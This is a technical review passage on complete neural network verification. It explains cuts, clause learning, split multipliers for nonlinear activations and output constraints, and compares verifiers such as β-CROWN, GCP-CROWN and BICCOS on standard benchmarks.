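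In the example, the verifier immediately closes both children of a tree that starts by splitting neuron 2, which produces the cuts s₂ ≤ 0 and s₂ ≥ 1. No value of s₂ satisfies both, so the property is proved and the verifier can abandon a tree that started with neuron 1.

For larger problems, this stage ends after a short time. BICCOS then keeps the tree it has expanded most often and discards the others, but retains the cuts found in them. Zhou and colleagues run five rounds, each of which splits the best 50 subproblems into 400 new ones, or eight per subproblem, presumably by trying four different neurons.

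### When a split fixes an indicator

Inferred cuts contain only indicators, so they depend on the correction for fixed indicators mentioned in the previous section. Without it, the verifier can produce a false proof.

Suppose the verifier has verified the branch z₁ ≤ 0 and inferred s₁ ≥ 1. In standard form, the cut is −s₁ ≤ −1, and its multiplier adds λ(1 − s₁) to the objective. On the other branch, z₁ ≥ 0, the indicator is 1 and this term is zero. But if the pass treats neuron 1 as an ordinary active neuron and omits its indicator, the term becomes λ and the bound becomes −0.6 + λ. With λ = 10, the bound would be 9.4, although the true minimum on the branch is 0.4. Gradient ascent would keep raising λ, so the verifier could "prove" any property.

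The error can also make a bound too loose. On the same branch, the earlier cut ẑ₂ + 1.5s₁ ≤ 2 gives a bound of −0.1 at λ = 1 with the indicator and −1.6 without it.

Zhou and colleagues correct the GCP-CROWN theorem by adding separate rules for split neurons. As before, let a be the neuron's coefficient on ẑ after adding the cuts, and let q be its entry in λᵀQ. Let β be the multiplier of its split. The rules follow from substituting the known values of ẑ and s:

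| Split | Known values | Coefficient on z | Added constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | ẑ = z, s = 1 | a − β | q |
| z ≤ 0 | ẑ = 0, s = 0 | β | 0 |

The pass then adds the neuron's entry in λᵀH to the coefficient on z, as it does for every neuron. The original rules apply to unsplit neurons.

The pass substitutes the fixed indicators as it goes, so the shared matrices H, G and Q stay unchanged, and each subproblem needs only its own splits and multipliers.

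Split and cut multipliers can also improve a bound together. On the branch z₁ ≤ 0, the cut s₂ ≤ 0 with λ = 1 gives a bound of 0.4. Adding the split multiplier β = 0.25 raises it to 0.525. The best value without the cut is β = 0.5, but with the cut in place it would give a bound of only 0.15, so the verifier has to tune the two multipliers together.

### What the cuts contributed

The table shows Zhou and colleagues' comparison of β-CROWN with three ways of adding cuts. The first three rows are small networks that classify color images, and the last two are benchmarks with much larger networks. Each entry gives the average number of subproblems visited and the percentage of properties proved. The averages cover only properties that needed branching and that the method proved. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much the cuts raised individual bounds.

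| Benchmark | No cuts | CPLEX cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts and multi-tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 63,810; 45.5% | 28,559; 48.5% | 18,614; 47.5% | 20,134; 47.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566; 51.0% | 18,271; 54.5% | 26,609; 55.0% | 8,254; 54.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 18,106; 47.5% | 17,310; 49.0% | 9,804; 52.0% | 9,013; 52.5% |
| cifar100-2024 | 1,886; 59.5% | 1,884; 59.5% | 1,465; 62.5% | 892; 61.5% |
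| tinyimagenet-2024 | 907; 67.5% | 809; 67.0% | 903; 70.0% | 897; 70.0% |

In every row, inferred cuts increased the share of properties proved. The subproblem counts are harder to interpret because each method proved a different set of properties. On CNN-A-Mix-4, β-CROWN has by far the lowest average count, but it proved the fewest properties. The other methods proved some harder ones, which probably raised their averages.

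A modest number of inferred cuts was enough. BICCOS without multi-tree search averaged between 91 and 169 cuts per property across all the benchmarks. CPLEX found between 268 and 5,635 on the networks where it returned any, and none on the two large benchmarks.

CPLEX cuts still work better on some small networks. On oval22, they raised the share of properties proved from 66.7% to 83.3%, while inferred cuts raised it to 73.3%. BICCOS can use both kinds, and its automatic setting, which turns on CPLEX cuts and multi-tree search depending on problem size, reached 86.7%.

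The evidence for multi-tree search is weaker. Adding it to inferred cuts raised the share of properties proved on two of ten benchmarks, lowered it on four and made no difference on four. The paper credits multi-tree search with raising CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%, but its results table gives that figure for the automatic setting. Multi-tree search without CPLEX cuts reached 52.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the cuts without the GPU method by adding them to a MIP solver. They compared this solver with Venus2, a verifier that uses a MIP solver with its own constraints on pairs of ReLU states. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, so at least some of the benefit comes from the cuts themselves.

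Multi-tree search takes about 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties. This is reasonable when the time limit is 200 seconds and the search would otherwise fail, but it only slows the verifier down on properties that β-CROWN can prove in a second or two.

### Clause learning in SAT-style verifiers

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) have long recorded failed combinations in a similar way, as clauses. A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. The cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 corresponds to the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive". If the search sets neuron 1 to active, the solver sets neuron 2 to inactive without exploring the branch where neuron 2 is active.

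*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) combines this technique with bound propagation in a verifier called NeuralSAT. A Boolean solver chooses neuron states, while linear programming and bound propagation check whether a counterexample could have those states. If none could, the solver traces the conflict back to the decisions that caused it.

For example, suppose the solver made neuron A inactive at its third decision and neuron B active at its sixth. Existing clauses then force C and D to be active because of B, and E to be active because of A and B together. Another clause forbids D and E from both being active. The solver traces this conflict back to the decisions on A and B alone, so it learns the shorter clause that A must be active or B inactive. It then returns to the third decision and makes B inactive, without reconsidering the fourth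 and fifth decisions.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search with different splits while keeping the clauses it has learned. This serves much the same purpose as multi-tree search, because old clauses can exclude combinations that the new tree has not yet reached. On 60 hard image-classification problems, restarts increased the number proved from 38 to 58, while α,β-CROWN solved all 60. The experiment did not include restarts without clause learning, so some of the gain from restarts may come from trying different splits.

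On the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause contained 16 neurons. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. This is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, and most of those excluded probably correspond to no real input.

A clause also has no effect until the search has fixed all but one of its neurons, whereas a cut can tighten a bound earlier. In the example network, the cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 raises the bound from −0.6 to −0.35, at λ = 0.5, before any neuron is split. Zhou and colleagues note that conflicts from a SAT solver could also serve as cuts, but leave this to future work.

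### Other ways to shorten a conflict

BICCOS chooses which splits to drop heuristically, then checks that the subproblem can still be verified without them. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the proof to identify which splits to drop. It combines the verifier Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When Marabou verifies a subproblem, the Farkas certificate shows which bounds the proof used. PICID traces these bounds back to the splits that produced them and leaves the other splits out of the learned clause.

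PICID avoids the difficulty with zero multipliers by representing the difference ẑ − z as a separate variable. Making a neuron active sets that variable's upper limit to zero. If the proof depends on replacing the triangle with an exact line, that limit appears in the certificate. Each learned clause also comes with a proof that an independent program can check.

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average than a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, on the properties that both tools proved. On false properties, it ranged from slower to 2.9 times faster. On a set of digit-recognition queries, PICID proved 209 properties and found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou proved 165 and found 36. The comparison covers the whole new design, so it does not show how much the shorter clauses contributed. NeuralSAT was faster still. It proved 135 of 180 aircraft collision-avoidance queries,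 compared with 95 for PICID without parallel processing, but fewer of its proofs passed their checks.

*DeepCDCL* (2024) moves the analysis to separate threads, which try to extract clauses from the paths already closed while other threads search for proofs. The search threads collect any new clauses at the start of each round, so they don't have to wait for the analysis.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) shortens the cuts from both BICCOS and PICID, most of which still contain unnecessary splits. It uses a graph that records when one neuron's state forces another's. In the earlier example with neuron 8, z₁ + z₈ = −1.5, so neuron 8 must be inactive whenever neuron 1 is active. Suppose a cut excludes the combination in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 8 is inactive:

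s₁ + s₂ − s₈ ≤ 1.

The condition on neuron 8 is redundant, so the cut can be shortened to s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1. This requires only a lookup in the graph, whereas BICCOS would have to compute another bound.

### Conflicts reused across related queries

Verifiers often check a series of similar properties of one network. For example, a program may test one radius after another to find the largest safe change to an image. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the conflicts from earlier checks instead of starting again each time.

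A conflict found in one verification query remains valid in a later query on the same network if the later input region is contained in the earlier one and no additional outputs count as violations. If the larger region has no counterexample with a given combination of ReLU states, the smaller region has none either. The conflict remains valid even if the earlier search timed out or found a counterexample elsewhere.

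A conflict found at one radius may not hold at a larger one. In the example network, no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 both active when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the radius grows from 1 to 1.2, the input (1.2, 1.2) gives f = −0.2, with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 exactly at zero, where it counts as either active or inactive. Reusing the old conflict could exclude this counterexample, so a search over radii can reuse conflicts only from larger radii.

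Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, with a SAT solver that checks each subproblem against the inherited conflicts. They tested it on three tasks:

- **Finding the safe radius around 1,000 digit images.** The number solved rose from 160 to 185, and the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times.
- **Splitting the input region when a query times out.** On 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times. Each smaller region inherits the conflicts of the region it came from.
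- **Finding a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classification.** The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. Of 1,000 images, just 70 produced conflicts that the method could reuse.

In the radius search, Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but they closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron's state only about eight times. Even so, closing a subproblem near the root can avoid a large part of the tree.

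Elsaleh and colleagues do not shorten the conflicts, so each may include splits that the proof did not need. Full-length conflicts can still help because each new verification query starts a new search tree, where they may exclude cases the search has not already ruled out. Shorter conflicts would apply more often, but finding them would take more analysis.

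## Multipliers for other activations and other constraints

Many networks contain operations that a single split cannot make linear, such as the smooth activations sigmoid, tanh and GeLU, or the product of two neurons' values. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch and bound to these operations with GenBaB, a method that is now part of α,β-CROWN.

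### Splitting at a chosen point

GenBaB takes a neuron with limits l and u, picks a point p between them, and creates one branch with z ≤ p and another with z ≥ p. It enforces the split with a Lagrange multiplier, as β-CROWN does. The two constraints are

z − p ≤ 0 and p − z ≤ 0.

Multiplying the constraint for a split at z = p by β ≥ 0 and adding the result to the objective contributes βz − βp in the first branch and βp − βz in the second. The coefficient on z is the same as for a ReLU split, but there is also a constant term, which is zero when p = 0.

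For a whole layer, let p⁽ⁱ⁾ be the vector of split points. The added term is β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾(z⁽ⁱ⁾ − p⁽ⁱ⁾), so the formula for the coefficients A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ doesn't change, and the constant becomes

c⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = c⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾d⁽ⁱ⁾ − β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾p⁽ⁱ⁾ + (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)b⁽ⁱ⁾.

Without the term in p, the bound might be invalid. In the branch z ≤ 1, for example, βz alone is positive when z is between 0 and 1, so the verifier could report a bound above the true minimum.

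Geometrically, adding the multiplier term βS(z − p) to a neuron's line tilts the line about its point at z = p, lowering it on the side the branch keeps and raising it on the side the branch excludes. For a ReLU, the pivot is always the origin.

A neuron that squares its input makes a convenient example, and squaring does occur in some of the models that Shi and colleagues verify. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let

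z = x₁ − x₂ and y = 9 − z² − 4x₁ − 4x₂.

The true minimum of y is 1, at the corner (1, 1). The tightest linear upper bound on z² between l and u is the chord (l + u)z − lu. This chord is the constant 4 on the full range from −2 to 2, which gives a lower bound of −3 on y.

Now split at p = 1. In the branch z ≥ 1 the chord is 3z − 2, so

y ≥ 11 − 7x₁ − x₂,

with minimum 3 at (1, 1), a corner the branch excludes. The multiplier adds β(1 − x₁ + x₂), and the minimum becomes 4 − |1 − β|. At β = 1 this is 4, the exact minimum on the branch.

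### Why both sides still need relaxing

In the other branch, z ≤ 1, the chord is 2 − z and the bound is −1, although the true minimum there is 1. No multiplier can improve this bound, because the lowest point is again (1, 1), which satisfies the split in this branch. The gap comes from the chord, which touches the curve only at z = −2 and z = 1.

Splitting a ReLU removes that neuron's relaxation, whereas splitting a curve produces two shorter curves that each need their own upper and lower lines. For the square function, the largest gap between chord and curve is (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval divides the gap by four but never brings it to zero.

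The completeness proof for β-CROWN doesn't apply here, because no finite number of splits makes the network linear. If the minimum of f is well above zero, enough splits should still prove the property, because the relaxation error shrinks with the intervals. But the size of the tree has no fixed limit, and a property that holds with no margin may never be proved.

The verifier may also split a neuron several times. If a branch confines z to the interval from p₁ to p₂, the two constraints have separate multipliers, β₁ and β₂, and contribute β₁(p₁ − z) + β₂(z − p₂). Raising both multipliers by t leaves the coefficient on z unchanged and lowers the constant by t(p₂ − p₁), so at most one multiplier should be positive.

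The choice of p also affects the bound. Splitting the example at 0 instead of 1 gives a bound of 1 in both branches and proves y > 0 immediately. GenBaB chooses p by minimizing the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, which for the square gives the midpoint, 0. It computes the best p in advance for a grid of limits between −5 and 5 and stores the results in a lookup table. Building the table took 49 to 112 seconds for networks with a single type of activation. Like CROWN's rule for the slope α, this rule is based on only one operation, so its choice may not be the best one for the output bound.

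Some neurons feed several operations. In an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, the same memory value enters both a tanh and a multiplication. GenBaB splits the value itself, so a single constraint tightens both relaxations. For a product, it can split either factor. The verifier relaxes a product to a plane that blends two valid planes, using a tunable weight α.

### What the experiments isolate

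Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers with various activations and asked GenBaB to prove that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the label. They removed the images that plain CROWN could already handle and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 per network, with a limit of 300 seconds each. For networks with four layers of 100 neurons, the numbers of images proved were:

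| Activation | No branching | Basic branching | Better choice of neuron | Better split points as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Basic branching splits every interval in the middle and chooses neurons by a generalized form of BaBSR, which discards part of the linear bound when it estimates the effect of a split. The better rule keeps that part and propagates it directly to the input using linear functions stored from the initial pass. This rule accounts for most of the improvement over basic branching, except on the GeLU network, where the choice of split points contributed almost as much.

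All of these experiments keep the multipliers, so they don't show how much β contributes at a nonzero split point. Another comparison suggests that nonzero splits sometimes add little. Shi and colleagues tested four vision transformers, which contain products, quotients and exponentials as well as ReLUs. Out of at most 300 images across the four models, α,β-CROWN verified 22 without branching, 235 when it split only ReLUs (at zero), and 242 when it could split any nonlinearity.

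The method has also proved properties other than robustness. In one benchmark, a network plans the output of power plants, and the plan is checked against the nonlinear equations of the electrical grid. GenBaB proved all 22 true properties, compared with 16 without branching and 21 with ReLU splits alone.

### Constraints on the output

Multipliers can enforce linear constraints other than ReLU splits, as they do with cuts, although some verifiers still use an LP solver for this. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the same network, splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs, and enforces those splits with an LP solver.

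*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) puts multipliers on a constraint on the output. Given a set of outputs, its method, INVPROP, finds a region that is certain to contain every input leading to them. It finds each side of that region by minimizing a linear function of the input, subject to the constraint that the output is in the given set.

Take the main example network and ask how small x₁ can be if f ≤ 0.5. With a multiplier μ ≥ 0, the quantity to minimize is

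x₁ + μ(f − 0.5).

The backward pass starts at the output with coefficient μ and adds x₁ when it reaches the input. With the original intermediate bounds, CROWN gives f ≥ 0.65 − 0.625x₁ − 0.625x₂, so the lower limit on x₁ is

0.15μ − |1 − 0.625μ| − 0.625μ.

At μ = 0 this is −1, the edge of the box. At μ = 1.6 it is −0.76.

The same constraint can tighten the hidden neurons, even though they come before the output. If f ≤ 0.5, the multiplier raises the lower limit of z₁ from −3.5 to −1.26 and narrows the range of z₂ from ±2 to ±1.76. Recomputing the upper lines with these limits raises the lower limit of x₁ to about −0.25. The true lower limit is 0.9, so further rounds are worthwhile.

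Ordinary bound propagation needs only one sweep through the layers. INVPROP sweeps repeatedly because each of its bounds can depend on all the others. It gives each bound its own slopes and multipliers and tunes them by projected gradient ascent.

Robustness verification also has an output constraint, since any counterexample must satisfy f ≤ 0. Assuming this constraint when bounding the hidden neurons can tighten their bounds. If the property is true, no input satisfies the constraint, and the bounds may eventually contradict each other, which also proves the property. Adding μf to the final objective f doesn't help by itself, because it gives (1 + μ)f with μ ≥ 0, and scaling a bound by a positive factor cannot change its sign.

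Kotha and colleagues tested this by running α,β-CROWN with and without INVPROP on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. They excluded the properties that the verifier could prove without tightening any hidden layer, which left 116. With five minutes per property, α,β-CROWN alone proved 48. Using INVPROP to apply the output constraint to the last two hidden layers raised this to 54 and made almost all the proofs faster. The gain was smaller on four digit-recognition networks, where the number of proofs rose from 149 to 154 out of 200 images.

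*PREMAP* (2024) also approximates the set of inputs that lead to given outputs, and attaches β-CROWN's multipliers to ReLU splits for the purpose.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

Output constraints are especially useful when a network controls a physical system, because the output of one time step is the input of the next. An engineer may want to know which starting states lead to a collision several steps later. Copying the controller and the equations of motion once per step turns this into a question about one deep network, with the output constrained to lie inside the obstacle.

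Kotha and colleagues tried this on a simulated object whose position and velocity are controlled by a small network. They bounded the dangerous starting states ten steps back from the obstacle, using 40 directions. The resulting region took 17.9 seconds to compute and had 1.46 times the area of the true set, which they estimated from a million samples. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programming, took 42.9 seconds and returned a region about 4,000 times too large.

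ReBreach-LP does not use the obstacle when it bounds the hidden neurons, which probably explains most of the difference. Kotha and colleagues found that the area of INVPROP's region fell by about four orders of magnitude over successive rounds of tightening.

Split multipliers have mattered less for these systems. On a standard set of control benchmarks, the branching rule of Akinwande and colleagues never split a neuron, because most of the looseness came from relaxing the equations of motion.

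### General nonlinear programs

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to optimization problems that need not involve a neural network. It minimizes a function f₀ over a box, subject to constraints f₁ ≤ 0, ..., fₘ ≤ 0, where the functions may contain products, powers, logarithms and trigonometric terms.

These constraints are not linear, so GEAR first runs bound propagation on each of them. This gives a linear function aᵢᵀx + cᵢ that never exceeds fᵢ(x). Any point that satisfies fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 must then also satisfy aᵢᵀx + cᵢ ≤ 0, and GEAR can attach a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to this inequality. The lower bound is

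min over the box of [a₀ᵀx + c₀ + Σ μᵢ(aᵢᵀx + cᵢ)].

Like complete clipping, GEAR applies the multipliers after the backward pass, so it can try many values without rerunning it. It takes a fixed number of Adam steps, also tries multipliers from a GPU method for linear programs, and keeps whichever multipliers give the best bound.

Suppose we minimize x₁ + x₂ for inputs between 0 and 1, subject to x₁x₂ ≥ 0.25. The minimum is 1, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. If the bounds ignore the constraint, every box containing the origin has a lower bound of 0, however small the box is, so branching alone can never finish.

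On this box, x₁x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁x₂ ≤ x₂. Using the first inequality, the constraint implies 0.25 − x₁ ≤ 0, and a multiplier of 1 gives

x₁ + x₂ + (0.25 − x₁) = x₂ + 0.25 ≥ 0.25.

An LP solver could use both inequalities at once and get 0.5. GenBaB could get the same bound by blending the two planes, since x₁x₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. GEAR's basic bound-propagation step keeps only one plane, which it chooses by a simple formula, and relies on splitting the box to close the rest of the gap. As in β-CROWN, speed on a GPU compensates for the looser bounds.

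Zhou and colleagues compared GEAR with six global solvers on 505 problems from two public collections, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. GEAR ran on a machine with one GPU and solved 421. Gurobi, the best of the others, solved 401 on the same machine's processor. At least one of the six solved 427, including 22 that GEAR missed, while GEAR solved 16 that none of them did.

They also added GEAR's components one group at a time. Adding clipping and bounds that use the constraints raised the number of problems solved from 269 to 366. Using the constraints therefore made a large difference, although the test did not separate the effect of the multipliers from that of clipping. GEAR was strongest on problems with few constraints and complicated functions. It solved none with more than 1,000 variables, and the conventional solvers did better on large structured problems such as water networks,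 where they can add strong cutting planes.

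## How the performance of complete verifiers changed

On one small image classifier, the average time to settle a property fell from about 40 minutes with BaBSR, which solves an LP for every subproblem, to four seconds with GCP-CROWN. Split multipliers and cuts produced part of this improvement, but so did GPUs and better splitting rules. Several published experiments allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

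### The oval20 benchmark

Those times come from oval20, a benchmark that many papers on complete verification use. It has three networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, that classify small color images, with 100 properties for each network. A property consists of an image, the size of the allowed change and one rival class. Each verifier has a time limit of one hour per property.

The table gives the mean time and the share of timeouts. Wang and colleagues published the first three rows, and Zhang and colleagues added the last two in the GCP-CROWN paper. Fast-and-Complete, the verifier of Xu and colleagues, ignores split constraints in its backward pass. The fourth row is for the MIP solver Gurobi run on the whole problem, with intermediate bounds from bound propagation with tuned slopes.

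| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |
| Gurobi with tuned bounds | 336 s, 3% | 204 s, 0% | 77 s, 0% |
| GCP-CROWN with CPLEX cuts | 4.1 s, 0% | 3.0 s, 0% | 3.9 s, 0% |

A timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so a few can account for most of a verifier's mean time. β-CROWN timed out on three Base properties, which contribute 108 seconds to its mean of 118. It averaged about 10.5 seconds on the other 97. The same calculation gives averages of about 100 seconds for the 83 properties that Fast-and-Complete solved and about 1,675 seconds for the 64 that BaBSR solved. The limit also understates the mean times of the slower verifiers, because a property that would take BaBSR a week adds only an hour to its total.

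GCP-CROWN solved every property in oval20 without timing out, and the slowest took a few minutes. Results on oval20 can therefore no longer show whether a newer verifier proves more properties.

The rows are not a controlled comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN themselves but took the results for BaBSR and Fast-and-Complete from those verifiers' developers. The hardware probably differed, so a ratio such as 2,368 to 118 probably reflects both a better algorithm and a faster machine. Xu and colleagues' own paper also gives slightly different times for its deepest network, presumably because they selected different properties.

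### How much the GPU contributed

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on a CPU. On Base, it averaged 249 seconds with 4% timeouts on a single core, compared with 118 seconds and 3% on the GPU. Using sixteen cores reduced the average only to 223 seconds, possibly because of limitations in the software library.

The GPU was only about twice as fast by these averages, largely because they include timeouts. Without timeouts, the average was about 110 seconds on one core and 10.5 on the GPU. The comparison is cleaner on Deep, where neither search timed out and both visited an average of 41 subproblems. One core took 47 seconds and the GPU took 5.7, about eight times faster. Wang and colleagues expect a larger speedup on bigger networks, where the GPU can do more work in parallel.

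The algorithm matters as well as the hardware. β-CROWN timed out on 4% of the Base properties on a single CPU core, while Fast-and-Complete timed out on 17% of them with a GPU.

### Bounding methods and splitting rules

The best results for β-CROWN use filtered smart branching (FSB), a newer splitting rule than BaBSR's. FSB takes the few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, tries splitting each one, and bounds the resulting children. It then picks the neuron whose split improves the bounds most. In the example network, FSB would choose neuron 2, whose split closes both children at once.

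Results on Base for several combinations help to separate the effect of the splitting rule from that of the bounding method:

| Bounding method | BaBSR splitting | FSB splitting |
|---|---|---|
| LP solver | 2,368 s, 36% | not reported |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s, 20% | 309 s, 7% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% |

Lagrangian decomposition also runs on a GPU and uses multipliers, but it solves each layer separately, and its multipliers make one layer's output agree with the next layer's input. With enough iterations it reaches the same bound as the LP, but Wang and colleagues report that this typically takes hundreds.

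Replacing decomposition with β-CROWN reduced the average time by a factor of 3.6 with BaBSR splitting and 2.6 with FSB. Switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced it by a factor of 2.6 with decomposition and 1.9 with β-CROWN. On this network, the splitting rule affected the average time almost as much as the choice between the two GPU bounding methods.

Wang and colleagues also compared bound propagation with an LP solver before any branching, on seven networks from the developers of SDP-FO, a verifier described below. Given the same intermediate bounds, the two methods verified the same percentage of images on every network. Bound propagation took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image, while the LP solver took 40 to 1,451 seconds. In theory the two bounds are equal at the best slopes, and here a short run of gradient steps came close enough to verify as many images.

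### Turning the multipliers off

Wang and colleagues also tested their method on oval20 with parts of it switched off. Tuning β reduced the running time more than tuning α, and tuning both worked best. Optimizing the intermediate bounds as well reduced the average time on Base from 140 to 118 seconds. On Deep it reduced the average number of subproblems from 100 to 41 but raised the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, because most properties there were so easy that the extra work took more time than it saved.

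The seven SDP-FO networks give clearer evidence about β. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) and the others small color images (CIFAR-10). Most were trained adversarially, which makes a network resist attacks but does not make it easy to verify. The table gives the percentage of 200 images for which each method proved robustness, with about three minutes per image. Wang and colleagues produced the first column by running their own code with β switched off. Zhou and colleagues produced the BICCOS column using the automatic setting, which can combine CPLEX cuts with inferred cuts.

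| Network | β off | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 66.0 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 33.0 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 38.5 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
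| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Mean | 46.1 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 56.3 | 59.3 |

The upper limit excludes images that the network misclassifies or for which an attack found a counterexample. Some of the remaining images may have counterexamples that the attack missed, so the limit may be higher than any verifier can reach.

With β off, the average result was 13.2 points below the limit. Turning β on closed about a third of that gap. The gain was 8.5 points on CNN-A-Mix and 8 on CNN-B-Adv, but zero on CNN-A-Adv-4, where little remained to prove. Wang and colleagues don't state which splitting rule the run without β used, so part of the gain may come from FSB.

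The later columns come from different papers, and hardware and software improved between them. When Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN in 2024, its average rose from 50.4% to 51.4% with no change in the method. Their rerun of GCP-CROWN averaged 53.8%, so on the same hardware, CPLEX cuts added 2.4 points and BICCOS another 2.5.

SDP-FO did much worse than β-CROWN, even though it uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization that can give a much tighter relaxation than the triangle relaxation. On the digit network, SDP-FO verified 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN verified 70.5% and averaged 21 seconds. In a separate comparison on two networks with 100 images each, β-CROWN found a tighter bound on every image, although it ran for three minutes and SDP-FO ran for nearly three hours. For these networks, solving many subproblems with a loose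 relaxation worked better than solving one problem with a tight relaxation.

On some small fully connected networks, the multipliers account for less of β-CROWN's advantage. β-CROWN verified 69.9% of 1,000 digit images on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA. But Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time limit tightening some intermediate bounds with a MIP solver before branching.

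### Why a search with more subproblems can finish sooner

On Base, BaBSR visited an average of 1,021 subproblems per property. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule visited about 510,000 and finished in less than a tenth of the time. It averaged about 0.4 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 2.3 seconds for BaBSR, because it bounds a thousand or more subproblems in one batch.

A higher average number of subproblems does not necessarily mean that β-CROWN searched less efficiently. The averages include properties that timed out, and a fast verifier visits far more subproblems in an hour than a slow one. BaBSR's average is low partly because it timed out on 36% of the properties while its search tree was still small. On Deep, β-CROWN solved every property with an average of 205 subproblems, while BaBSR averaged 401 and timed out on 39% of the properties.

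Speed can make up for a looser bound only up to a point. If a bound is too loose to close a subproblem, the verifier has to split again, and each level of splits can double the number of subproblems. A verifier that is 5,000 times faster can handle about 12 extra levels in the same time if every subproblem splits, since 2¹² is 4,096. Cuts help most on properties that would need more extra levels than that.

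On Base, GCP-CROWN visited an average of 2,581 subproblems, compared with about 208,000 for β-CROWN with FSB. Much of this reduction must come from the three properties that β-CROWN failed to solve, since those searches ran for the full hour. On Deep, where β-CROWN had no timeouts, the cuts saved less than two seconds.

### Cuts on the oval21 benchmark

The oval21 benchmark has 30 harder properties of similar networks. An attack found counterexamples for three of them, which left at most 27 to prove. In the 2021 verification competition, three tools tied for the most proofs with 11 each, and one of them was α,β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN proved 23. (The text of the paper gives 22, but its table gives 23, which fits the reported timeout rate of four in 30.)

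Gurobi with tuned bounds proved 15 properties, more than any tool in the competition, although it was slower on average than β-CROWN on all three oval20 networks. GCP-CROWN, which combines a MIP solver's cuts with fast branching on a GPU, proved more than either approach alone. MN-BaB, whose constraints link neurons within one layer, proved 10.

The increase from 11 to 23 compares a competition entry with a later experiment, so other changes may account for some of it. The gain was smaller when Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware. On the 2022 version of the benchmark, cuts raised the number of proofs from 20 to 25.

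On cifar10-resnet, a benchmark of residual networks, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of 72 properties in the 2021 competition and GCP-CROWN proved 63.

### Networks with millions of parameters

In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that all branch-and-bound verifiers were limited to fairly small models, far from the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs. The cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks are still below that scale, but their networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, and CPLEX returns no cuts for these networks in time.

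In the Clip-and-Verify paper, Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN and BICCOS with and without clipping, all on the same hardware. The table gives the number of properties proved:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
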